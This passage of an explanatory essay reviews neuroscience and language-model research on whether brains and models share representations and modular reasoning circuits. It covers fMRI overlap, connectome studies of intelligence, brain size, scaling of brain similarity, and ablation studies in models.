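The 2018 lesion study fits a wider body of work that separates language from other kinds of thinking. In 2011, Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher located the language regions in each volunteer and found that these regions responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music. Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson had found in 2009 that logical inferences that depended on words such as "or" and "if" engaged different regions from inferences that depended on grammar, such as the step from "X gave Y to Z" to "Z was given Y by X".

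In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe damage to left-hemisphere language regions. The men could not reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion", yet they could still calculate, including in problems where the order of the numbers mattered. Results from Assem and colleagues are consistent with this separation between language and arithmetic. Volunteers heard both sums and stories, but the sums produced more activity in the multiple-demand network.

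The separation isn't total. People may use the multiple-demand network when a language task is hard or when a stroke has damaged their language regions. The separation does make it unlikely that adults rely on their language regions for all reasoning, but it doesn't show that people could have learned mathematics without language.

The learned-circuits view readily explains the separation, because learning language and learning arithmetic would produce different circuits. The single-algorithm view is also compatible with it. On that view, everyday language is mostly practised skill, so the general component need not be in the same regions. The finding matters more for the human–model test, because a match between humans and models in language regions provides little evidence about reasoning.

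### Scanning people on many tasks

Three contrasts are a small sample of what people can do. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, 60 young adults attempted 12 tasks from an intelligence test in the scanner, each for three minutes in total. The researchers mapped the voxels active in each task and compared the maps using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (voxels active in both tasks) / (voxels active in task A + voxels active in task B)

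The overlap score is 0 when two tasks' activation maps share no voxels and 1 when the maps are identical. The average score across pairs of tasks was 0.8, and the lowest was 0.7. If each task activated 1,000 voxels, a pair with the average score would share 800.

This is the closest published number to the "lots of similarity" that the commenter expected on Ruthenis's view, but some of the overlap could come from chance or from the way the tasks were done. Two random maps would have a Dice coefficient roughly equal to the fraction of the brain that each covers, so two tasks that each activate half the brain would score about 0.5 by chance. All 12 tasks also required people to look, think and respond in the same scanner. The researchers explain the overlap without a single general component. They propose that each task draws on a sample of the brain's networks, and that performance correlates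 across tasks because these samples overlap, much as in Thomson's account.

Other teams have used far more tasks to map differences. In 2019, Maedbh King and colleagues scanned 24 people on 26 tasks with 47 conditions, covering areas such as movement, memory, language and social judgement. They focused on the cerebellum, which looks much the same throughout under a microscope, and found distinct functional regions whose borders helped predict activity in new tasks. In 2020, Tomoya Nakai and Shinji Nishimoto scanned six people on 103 tasks. They described each task by the mental functions it involves, then fitted an encoding model to predict each voxel's activity from those descriptions. The model could predict activity for tasks it had not been fitted to.

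That success favours the learned-circuits prediction that similarity follows shared skills and materials. It doesn't rule out a general component, which might be one of the functions that many tasks share. The tasks also varied in familiarity, difficulty and content together, so we can't tell from the results whether unfamiliar tasks share something that practised ones lack.

### Overlapping regions with different patterns

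The same scans can look similar or different depending on how the researcher compares them. Suppose three regions have activity levels of 5, 6 and 7 during algebra and 7, 6 and 5 during journey planning. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between the sets of active regions, so it is 1 because all three are active in both tasks. Correlation measures how closely the patterns of highs and lows match and is unaffected by the average level. Here it is −1, because the regions most active in one task are the least active in the other.

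Assem and colleagues found a milder version of this in real brains. They averaged the activity of each of the 27 regions in each contrast, then compared these activity profiles between two independent groups of about 210 people. The two groups' profiles correlated above 0.98 for the same contrast, but only at about 0.5 to 0.6 for different contrasts. Noise can't explain the gap, because it would also have lowered the correlations for the same contrast. Regions in the upper frontal lobe were relatively more active for memory, some near the front of the brain for relational reasoning, and several in the upper parietal lobe for arithmetic.

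So a researcher who had run the 2023 test on these people could have reported either strong overlap or a moderate correlation. The result would also have depended on how much of the brain the comparison covered. Assem and colleagues correlated the profiles only across regions that respond to all three contrasts. Adding regions that respond to none of them would probably have raised the correlation, because the profiles would then share a large difference between active and inactive regions.

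The similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 is consistent with both views. On the single-algorithm view, the differences could come from the contents of the tasks. A patchwork of learned circuits could also explain both the differences and the similarity, if tasks that share skills use overlapping circuits. The multiple-demand regions may not even contain separate circuits. In the likely macaque counterparts of these regions, many neurons have "mixed selectivity", meaning they respond to particular combinations of task features. The same neurons can therefore take part in two tasks and produce a different pattern in each.

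To tell the views apart, researchers would need to look for patterns of brain activity that recur at the same step of different problems. If activity when a person discovers a rule were similar in algebra and journey planning, but different from activity when the person applies the rule, the similarity would be hard to explain by shared content. Neither the three contrasts nor the 12 test tasks separate these steps, because each scan averages over a whole block of problems.

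### Whole-brain connections

Recent work on intelligence has shifted from asking which brain regions are active to asking how the whole brain is connected. Aron Barbey, now at the University of Notre Dame, proposes in his Network Neuroscience Theory that general intelligence (g) comes from how the entire brain network is organised. He, Ramsey Wilcox and two colleagues tested the theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using data from 831 young adults in the Human Connectome Project.

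Wilcox and Barbey combined scans of the nerve-fibre tracts that link brain regions with scans of brain activity at rest, then used machine learning to predict each person's g. The predictive connections were spread over many networks. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that models limited to a single network were less accurate than models of the whole brain. Wilcox and Barbey also checked their findings in a separate group of 145 people.

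People with higher g also relied more on weak, long-distance connections. They had regions better placed to push the brain into hard-to-reach states. Their brains were closer to a "small-world" network, which has tight local clusters and short routes between them.

In *Ramsey Wilcox*, an Our Narratives interview, Wilcox compares this organisation to the plumbing of a house. The pipes determine where water can go, but someone still has to turn on the tap, which he likens to executive control. On this account, abilities rise and fall together because they all use the same pipes.

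Barbey's group presents the findings as a challenge to theories that place g in one region or network, including Duncan's. But the two sides could both be right, because they measured different things in data from the Human Connectome Project. Assem and colleagues asked which regions are more active, on average, when people do something difficult. Wilcox and Barbey used scans of people who weren't doing a task, and asked what distinguishes those with high scores from those with low ones. People may all need the same regions for difficult tasks, yet score differently because of other features of their brains.

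*Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* takes a step towards combining the two approaches by recording people's brain activity while they take the test. Performance was related to how widely particular frontal and parietal regions communicated with the rest of the brain over long-range connections. This finding gives those regions a special role but does not show that intelligence is located in them.

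The largest study so far also found associations with g across most of the brain. In an April 2026 preprint, Buchanan and colleagues mapped nerve-fibre connections in 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. They divided the brain into 85 regions and kept 818 connections that appeared reliably in all three of their cohorts. When they measured connections by the number of estimated fibre paths, 72 of the 85 regions showed a significant association with g.

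These associations were small. For whole-network measures based on fibre paths, the typical standardised coefficient was 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in g (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Much of the association may reflect brain size, since the number of fibre paths correlated at 0.80 with brain volume. When the researchers adjusted the number of paths for the size of each region, the average association per region fell from 0.10 to 0.03. But they suspect that larger brains have more wiring capacity, so the adjustment may remove part of the true effect.

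Fluid intelligence, the ability at the centre of the dispute, has proved harder to predict. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, brain connections predicted general intelligence best and fluid intelligence worst. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* tested several of the theory's measures of how easily regions can steer the brain, and found that they share too much variance to tie each one to its own kind of intelligence.

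A general ability that depends on the whole network fits the learned-circuits view. Better communication would help every circuit learn and help circuits work together, without requiring a general-purpose algorithm. The findings count against a single site much more than against a single algorithm, because learning could have spread the algorithm over many regions. Ruthenis could also argue that everyone runs the same algorithm and that connections determine how well it runs.

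### Brain size

Brain size entered the AI debate through an exchange between Shulman and Yudkowsky. If people are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have more of the same brain tissue, developers might reach general intelligence by building larger versions of existing networks. Shulman's neuron counts gave this idea some support, since they showed that primates have densely packed neurons even in large brains. He also asked whether people with larger brains tend to have greater ability.

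People with larger brains tend to score modestly higher on tests of cognitive ability. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the ability tests. Buchanan and colleagues give about 0.3. At that value, brain volume accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in ability, and someone one standard deviation above average in brain size would be expected to score about 4.5 IQ points above average. Shulman also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24, which measures how far the same genetic differences influence both traits. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so most of the genetic variation in ability has little to do with brain size.

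Shulman suggested that some of the rest may come from mildly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. Some may also come from differences in how much attention people give to learning and abstract thought, how long their childhood lasts, or how willing they are to follow a long chain of reasoning. He saw a parallel in neural networks, whose ability also depends on more than their size.

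Shulman found large animals hard to explain. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person and an orca more than 60 times, so a big brain would be a small added burden for either. He guessed that an animal without hands gains four to ten times less from being clever, but the difference in body mass is larger than that. Neuron counts help somewhat, because although an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk. Shulman still told Yudkowsky that he did not find the available explanations fully satisfying.

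The modest correlation among people is weaker evidence against the size argument than it seems. Adult human brains vary little in volume compared with the roughly threefold gap between people and chimpanzees, and a factor that varies little within a group can't explain much of the variation in that group, even if it matters a lot between groups.

On the learned-circuits view, size sets how much a brain can learn, and upbringing, motivation and tissue quality determine how much it does learn. Volume accounting for 9 per cent of the variation is consistent with this view and also with the single-algorithm view, since a general algorithm should run better on a larger brain too. No correlation within one species can decide between the two views. They differ over what would happen to a chimpanzee with a human-sized brain and a human childhood. Cannell should expect something near a human mind,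 while on Shah's reading Yudkowsky should expect a very capable ape.

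## Whether more capable models are more similar to the brain

The shared-representations view holds that capable systems converge on the same representations of the world. If so, more capable models should be more similar to the brain, whatever their design. This is the view's main prediction about brains, and researchers can test it because AI developers often build the same network in many sizes.

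Most researchers have measured size instead of capability, because a model's number of parameters (its weights) is easy to look up. But larger models also usually predict text better, their developers often train them on more text, and their layers produce longer vectors, which give an encoding model more numbers to fit to the brain data. Any of these differences could raise the score. A higher score would support the prediction if it came from skill, but not if it was a side effect of measuring with longer vectors.

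### Early evidence that size helps

In their podcast study, Antonello and colleagues found that scores rose with the logarithm of model size, from 125 million parameters to 30 billion. The total gain was about 15 per cent, measured in three people. On a logarithmic trend, each doubling adds the same amount. The largest model was 240 times the size of the smallest, so a doubling added about

15% × log(2) / log(240) ≈ 1.9%

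of the smallest model's score. The trend was steady but shallow. Models trained on sound instead of text improved by a comparable amount.

In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) tested 28 models from eight families, with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. They averaged scans of 48 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince* into one recording, which reduces noise but hides differences between people. In the quarter of voxels where people's responses agreed most, the models' average scores correlated with the logarithm of their size at 0.95. One family, Mamba, uses a recurrent design instead of a transformer, but it scored only slightly below transformers of similar size. This lends some support to a theory that predicts design shouldn't matter much.

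Size predicted brain scores less well among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, where the correlation was 0.28 and not significant. Brain scores in this group still correlated strongly with skill, at −0.85 with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, and at 0.81 with results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a passage. Ten models are too few to rule out an effect of size, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The ten also came from older and newer families, so the more skilled models may have had better training data.

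Recordings from electrodes inside the skull show a similar pattern. Ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and researchers compared their brain activity with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size and levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. They also rose with size within one family of models all trained on the same text, so differences in training text can't explain the whole trend.

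*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of model size and instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Fifty people read five science articles in a scanner that also tracked their eye movements. The researchers compared their brain activity with the models' attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. The match improved as model size increased from 774 million to 65 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off, but instruction-tuned models matched no better than untuned models of the same size. A second experiment, with a Chinese audiobook and newer models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave the same result.

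Instruction tuning makes a model much more useful but had no effect on brain scores, which suggests that the scores don't track usefulness in general. They could still track skill at predicting text, because tuning had not improved the models' predictions of the articles. The volunteers were also reading rather than following instructions. When listeners to the audiobook answered comprehension questions, the tuned version scored slightly lower than the untuned one at 8 billion parameters (0.211 against 0.219) and slightly higher at 70 billion (0.259 against 0.243). Gao and colleagues caution that tuned models might fit brain activity better if people were scanned while carrying out instructions, but had no such recordings to test.

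### How much comes from longer vectors

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also tested a baseline that gives each word a fixed random vector. Its score was above zero and rose when they lengthened the vectors from 300 to 1,024 numbers. The longer vectors contained no more information about language, but they gave the regression more ways to tell words apart.

The same thing could happen as models grow. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested 25 models, with vectors ranging from 768 to 9,216 numbers, on two fMRI datasets and three datasets of reading times. Before controlling for vector length, they found that larger models predicted the human data significantly better in three of the five datasets.

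They then turned to Pythia, a family of models whose developers published versions saved throughout training. An untrained Pythia model has the same design and vector length as the finished one, but random weights. Lin and colleagues scored both and calculated

gain from training = r_trained − r_untrained

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual human responses. If larger models learned more brain-like representations, the gain should have grown with size. It shrank. Untrained models improved with size on most of the datasets, and trained models improved less. Across five datasets and four depths in the network, the gain fell significantly in 14 of 20 tests and did not rise in any. For models above a few billion parameters, it dropped to zero on three datasets, including both fMRI ones.

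This is strong evidence that vector length inflated the earlier trend, but it doesn't show that a large model learns nothing brain-like. Suppose an untrained model and a trained model both score 0.20, the first because it encodes sentence position and the second because it encodes word meaning. The gain from training would be zero, even though the two models predict different parts of the brain activity. To detect this, researchers would have to fit both models together and measure what each adds to the prediction.

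The way Lin and colleagues divided the data may also have raised the untrained models' scores. For the Pereira recordings, they followed Schrimpf and colleagues in putting sentences from the same passage in both the training and the test data. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that holding out whole topics lowers the scores of untrained models more than those of trained ones. A stricter division of the Pereira data might therefore have shown a larger gain from training.

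Another way to control for vector length is to use the same number of features from every model. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with a functional localiser, a method from neuroscience. They gave each model sentences and strings of nonwords, and kept the 128 units that responded most selectively to the sentences. With this control, size no longer reliably predicted brain similarity across eight Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But 128 units are a small part of a large model, and may leave out some of what the extra size adds.

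The researchers who used electrodes instead compressed every model's vectors to the same length. All the scores fell, but larger models still scored higher. The remaining disagreement may come from the compression method, the models or the recordings. Vector length clearly explains some of the original trend, and it may explain nearly all of it when Pythia models are compared with fMRI data.

### Whether the improvement stops

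Some recent comparisons found no benefit from size above a few billion parameters, even without a correction for vector length. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three model families on scans of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models had the same average score, 0.073 above the 1.5-billion model's on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling. The other two families showed a similar pattern, and so did Qwen2.5 when the same nine people read the stories instead. The paper gives conflicting statistics on whether the 3-billion model was significantly better than the 7-billion one.

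In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of model from each of three families, using the same *Little Prince* recordings in three languages as Yang and colleagues. The models with 13 or 14 billion parameters did not match the brain systematically better than those with about 7 billion. This comparison was incidental to the paper, and it used only each model's final layer, which often matches the brain less well than the middle layers do.

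A shallow logarithmic trend is hard to tell from a flat line over ranges this short. On the trend that Antonello and colleagues found, the doubling in Cui's comparison should add only about 2 per cent, and going from 3 to 14 billion parameters should add about 4 per cent, or roughly 0.04 on Oota's scale. In Oota's study, differences of 0.028 between other pairs of models weren't significant, so nine people may not have been enough to detect a gain of 0.04. However, the improvement from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters was several times larger than the trend predicts, so for these models the curve seems to rise steeply and then flatten.

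The flat part could also come from the experiment. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already scored 0.92 of the estimated noise ceiling, which left larger models little room to improve. The researchers also gave the models at most 20 words of context, so the experiment couldn't detect an advantage in using longer passages. And they fitted their regressions to 3,737 readings per person, about a ninth as many as in the podcast study, where having too few readings may already have lowered the widest models' scores.

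Context also seems to affect how well the order of a model's layers matches the timing of brain responses. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested 17 models against brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This ordering depended on the model's size and the length of context it received. So even if a small and a large model have similar overall scores, their layers may not follow the brain's timing equally well.

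### Skill at language and other skills

Oota and colleagues found that a model's skill and its similarity to the brain can vary separately. Compressing models by storing their weights less precisely weakened some of their abilities with grammar and connected text but usually changed their brain scores little. Deleting half the weights in the main parts of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered its brain score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Models with about 1 billion parameters kept much of their performance on language tests but matched the brain noticeably worse than larger models.

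A much more damaging intervention had a much larger effect. Cui and colleagues located the weights that mattered most across several languages and set the top 1 per cent of them to zero. One model's perplexity rose from 6.75 to over 3 million, so it could no longer usefully predict text. Brain scores fell by 60 per cent on average, which means that 40 per cent of the score survived with almost no language ability. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly found that untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones, even with whole topics held out.

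AlKhamissi and colleagues tested Pythia models at 34 points in their training to see when the rest of the score appears. The training covered about 300 billion tokens of text. A model's size and vector length stay constant as it trains, so this comparison avoids the main problem with comparing models of different sizes. Brain similarity peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, within about the first 3 per cent of training. It then levelled off or declined, while the models kept improving at other things.

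The early rise in brain similarity tracked the models' *formal competence*, their command of grammar and other rules of language, which also levelled off early. *Functional competence*, which includes using world knowledge and everyday reasoning, developed later and tracked brain similarity less closely. As the models became better than people at predicting the next word, the link between prediction and brain similarity faded. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this as models outgrowing the human language network. They argue that the recordings still leave room for better models, so they don't think the noise ceiling alone explains the early peak.

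Most people rely more on the left hemisphere for language. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that small models match both hemispheres about equally, while larger ones match the left better. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that this difference also appears during training, between 5 and 13 billion tokens, just as the model begins to write well-formed sentences. Its timing did not follow the model's progress in school mathematics or on tests of world knowledge and common sense. One of those tests, HellaSwag, had correlated strongly with brain scores across finished models. That earlier correlation may therefore reflect good training in general more than common sense in particular.

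*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes a model tuned on brain data to increase its brain similarity, as well as the one trained to reduce it. In many comparisons, the tuned model did better on language tasks than the original. This makes a link between brain similarity and language skill more believable, but provides little evidence about a link with reasoning or planning.

The shared-representations view doesn't easily explain why models keep getting more capable without becoming more similar to the brain. Its supporters could reply that the language network represents only a small part of what a person knows, and that knowledge of the world should instead improve the match elsewhere in the brain. The results fit the views of Ruthenis and Cannell, who should both expect the models of 2023 to match language regions well whether or not the models can plan. A plateau in similarity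 to language regions also fits Byrnes's view, but it could just mean that the models had learned everything those regions represent.

### Training data

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, kept size and design nearly constant and changed the language of the training text. They compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained on text that was about 90 per cent English, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and number of parameters but was trained on text that was about 55 per cent Chinese. They reduced every model's vectors to 100 numbers so that vector length couldn't explain the results. The brain data again came from the *Little Prince* recordings.

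The table gives average scores as a share of the noise ceiling. It also includes XLM-R, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters.

| Model | English listeners | French listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Training text made a larger difference than any of the size effects above. XLM-R has about a twelfth of LLaMA's parameters, but it nearly equalled LLaMA for English listeners and easily beat it for the other two groups. A researcher who tested only English models on English speakers might have attributed a high score to the transformer design, when much of it depended on the training text.

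Each language group was scanned at a different site, so comparing scores across columns is risky. The reversal between LLaMA and Baichuan is safer because it appears within both the English and Chinese groups. The two training sets may still differ in quality as well as language. Guo and colleagues also looked at how brain similarity changes with the grammatical distance between languages, but three languages are too few to establish a general pattern.

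Training data probably affects a model's similarity to the brain partly by changing how capable the model is. LLaMA was trained on little Chinese, so it should also be worse at understanding Chinese. Guo's comparison shows that a model has to learn the language the listeners hear, but it can't separate the effect of exposure to that language from the effect of ability in it. The comparison doesn't contradict the claim that capable systems converge, because LLaMA wasn't very capable in Chinese. It does show that parameter count is a poor substitute for capability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they know about the material that people hear in the scanner.

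### Convergence that a control removes

Huh and colleagues based much of their case for convergence on nearest-neighbour measures, which can also rise for reasons unrelated to content. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in networks trained on EEG recordings. They compared 14 EEG networks with each other and with models of vision and language, using data from six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*.

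Brain activity and television both change gradually, so two networks can treat neighbouring moments as alike even if they have nothing else in common. To measure this effect, the researchers shifted one network's sequence of vectors in time relative to the other's, moving whatever ran off the end back to the beginning. The shifted sequence is as smooth as before, but its moments no longer correspond to the same scenes. Any similarity that remains comes from smoothness or chance, and the researchers subtracted it:

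corrected similarity = measured similarity − average similarity after shifting

For one pairing, the EEG family FEMBA and the vision family DINOv2, nearest-neighbour overlap increased with the size of the EEG network. The overlap after shifting increased about as fast, and without that comparison the increase would have looked like convergence. Nearly every pair still had some real similarity, but the corrected similarity didn't consistently grow with size.

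Other results held after the correction. EEG networks that better recovered standard features of the recordings, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, were more similar to networks from other EEG families. Their overall arrangement, measured with centred kernel alignment, was also more similar to that of language models. Nearest-neighbour overlap with language models was not consistently related to quality. Waehner and colleagues conclude that EEG networks converge as they become more capable, but not necessarily as they become larger.

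This experiment tested a different claim from the studies of language models and fMRI. It varied the quality of models *of brain recordings*, so a closer match with a language model doesn't show that better language models are more brain-like. The sample was also small, with six people and one television series. But the shifting control would be useful for testing any claim that networks and brains converge over a film or a story, because gradual changes in the material can produce similarity that grows with model size.

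### What happened in vision

Vision researchers had encountered a similar problem earlier. For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects in photographs also tended to match the brain's visual system better. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this trend had reversed in inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. The newest and most accurate networks had become worse at predicting recordings from monkeys. Linsley and colleagues suspected that these networks relied on image features that primates don't use. When they trained networks to use the parts of an image that people find informative, the networks matched the brain better.

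Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf then trained hundreds of vision networks, systematically varying their size and training data. As they scaled the networks up, behaviour on recognition tasks kept becoming more human-like, but similarity to neural recordings levelled off. The recordings may partly explain this, since the best vision models already come close to the between-animal standard that Feather and colleagues proposed.

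In 2025, Guobin Shen and colleagues compared hundreds of language and vision models with fMRI data and found that models with better task performance generally had higher brain similarity. The relationship was considerably weaker for vision than for language. The comparison included many weak models, which can produce a strong overall correlation even if brain similarity has stopped rising among the best models. Linsley's result is more relevant to forecasts because it concerns the most capable models, and a future AI system would be at that end of the range.

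As language models become more capable, their similarity to the brain might rise at first and then level off or fall, as it did for vision models. The Pythia results suggest this, but similarity fell in vision models as they became more accurate on a narrow task. Language models have to learn about many subjects to predict text, which could keep their representations closer to human ones for longer.

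### Which models researchers have tested

The language model studies cover a wide range of sizes but only a few generations. The table lists the models in eight of the studies above. "Equal features" means the researchers controlled for vector length.

| Study | Main models | Largest size in the main comparison | Equal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonello and colleagues | OPT, LLaMA | 30 billion | No |
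| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | GPT-2 to Qwen1.5 | 14.2 billion | No |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2, LLaMA, with LLaMA 3 in the second experiment | 65 billion | No; used attention weights |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Pythia | 6.9 billion | Yes, 128 units |
| Lin and colleagues | Pythia, with Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 in the uncontrolled part | 12 billion with the control | Yes, untrained versions |
| Oota and colleagues | Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 | 14 billion | No |
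| Cui and colleagues | LLaMA 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral | 14 billion | No |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA 2, Baichuan 2, Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Yes, 100 components |

The newest model families tested, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, came out in the first half of 2025, about a year and a half before October 2026. They appear only in the part of Lin's work that doesn't control for vector length. The most careful evidence on size and training stage comes from Pythia, a family released in 2023. The papers published in 2026 mostly cover models from 2023 and 2024. None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial systems, whose internals are private.

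Pythia models are further behind current systems in ability than the dates suggest. They can write grammatical text but do poorly at tasks current systems handle routinely, such as multi-step mathematics problems and programming projects. A plateau in brain similarity across Pythia models is good evidence about what happens once a network has learned grammar, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it learns to reason, because few of the models tested could reason well and the volunteers were only reading or listening to stories.

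## Whether models organise reasoning as the brain does

Studies of language regions can provide only limited evidence about general intelligence, however capable the models become. People do much of their reasoning outside those regions, so a model could match activity there almost perfectly and still lack whatever people use to solve new problems. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) identifies formal competence, which covers grammar and word patterns, with the computations that people carry out in the language network. On its account, a match in that network concerns formal competence.

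In the brain, language, difficult problems and thoughts about other people engage different networks. Some researchers have looked inside models for a similar division. Others have compared models with recordings from the brain regions people use to reason.

### Functional localisers applied to models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models with the language localiser that they later used on Pythia. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, and compared each unit's responses to the two sets at the output of every layer. They called the 1 per cent of units most selective for sentences the model's language network. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 units in total, so its language network contains about 1,300.

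The researchers then disabled language-selective units in ten models. Given the words "The quick brown fox", a Mistral model normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing 1 per cent of its units at random. Without its language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". On standard language tests, disabling the most language-selective one in 800 units clearly reduced performance, while disabling the same number at random had almost no effect.

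The same team looked for counterparts of two other brain networks in the models. For the multiple-demand network, they compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, all written out in words. For the theory-of-mind network, which is active when people think about what others believe, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, map or sign. Both sets of stories involve something that misrepresents the world, but only in the first set is it a person's belief.

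If a model has a multiple-demand network, disabling it should hurt performance more on harder problems. The researchers tested ten models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty and found this pattern in three. Disabling the social units had the expected effect in four models. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers used only one test for each ability.

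A follow-up involving two of the researchers makes even the positive cases look doubtful. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the units that a localiser ranked highest reduced performance no more than disabling random units. On one mathematics test, disabling the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic contrast also mattered more for social questions than units from the social contrast did.

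The problem may lie in the localiser rather than the models. In people, hard sums engage a network that also responds to logic puzzles and memory tasks, so a few sums are enough to find it. In a model, comparing hard sums with easy ones might instead pick out units that respond to long numbers. Units, like brain regions, can also be very active during a task without being needed for it.

### Finding the neurons that each task needs

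Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by selecting neurons for their effect on the model's answer. They wrote problems in pairs that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated the importance of each neuron i as

importance_i = (z_i for the original − z_i for the alternative) × ∂m/∂z_i

Here z_i is the neuron's activity, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the changed detail and the answer depends on its response. The derivative lets researchers estimate this for every neuron at once, without disabling them one by one.

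The researchers did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects and nine tested reasoning about people. For each task they took the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons, then compared the sets for every pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for pairs of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for pairs of different kinds.

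They also replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the alternative problem, and measured the effect on other tasks:

| Neurons altered | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

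Shared vocabulary could produce some of this grouping, since problems about people all mention people. To check, Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

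The language result also differs from the one in the localiser study. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units could not do any task given in words, because it could no longer understand the question. Han and colleagues altered a smaller, more specific set of neurons that control grammatical details such as whether a verb is singular. Their models then made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, which is closer to what happens in people with damaged language regions.

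Han and colleagues' finding is the best evidence so far that models divide up reasoning roughly as brains do. They suggest that the division stops different computations from interfering with each other. Neuroscientists sometimes explain the division in brains by the energy it saves, but a language model's training doesn't reward using fewer neurons. The finding fits the learned-circuits view well, since a single training process produced separate circuits for separate kinds of problem. It fits Ruthenis's view equally well, because a system without a general component should be a collection of separate skills.

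The comparison with the multiple-demand network is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues treat that network as the human system for formal reasoning, but it responds to many kinds of difficulty, so a true counterpart in a model should also matter for a hard problem about falling objects. The two versions of each problem in this study were about equally hard, so the method was not designed to find neurons that respond to difficulty.

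A general component could also lie in the overlap between domains. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds, whereas two random sets, each containing 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons, would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent. The shared neurons may only help the model read questions and choose answers, but nobody has tested whether they matter more for unfamiliar problems.

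The study used no brain recordings. The researchers assigned each task to a brain network based on earlier work, and they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested against brain responses. They suggest using models to predict which human brain networks a new task will engage. Scanning people as they do the same 46 tasks could connect the cross-task test with the human–model test, because researchers could check whether the pairs of tasks that share the most neurons in models also produce the most similar scans.

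### Brain similarity in reasoning regions

Direct comparisons with reasoning regions are scarcer than some reporting implies. Foom, an online magazine, reported that AI programs strongly resemble large-scale brain regions and described commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". The report was based on the study of Pythia models by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which compared the models with the brain's language network. AlKhamissi told the magazine that models were "probably" still becoming more similar to the brain, but that researchers in his field were not sure.

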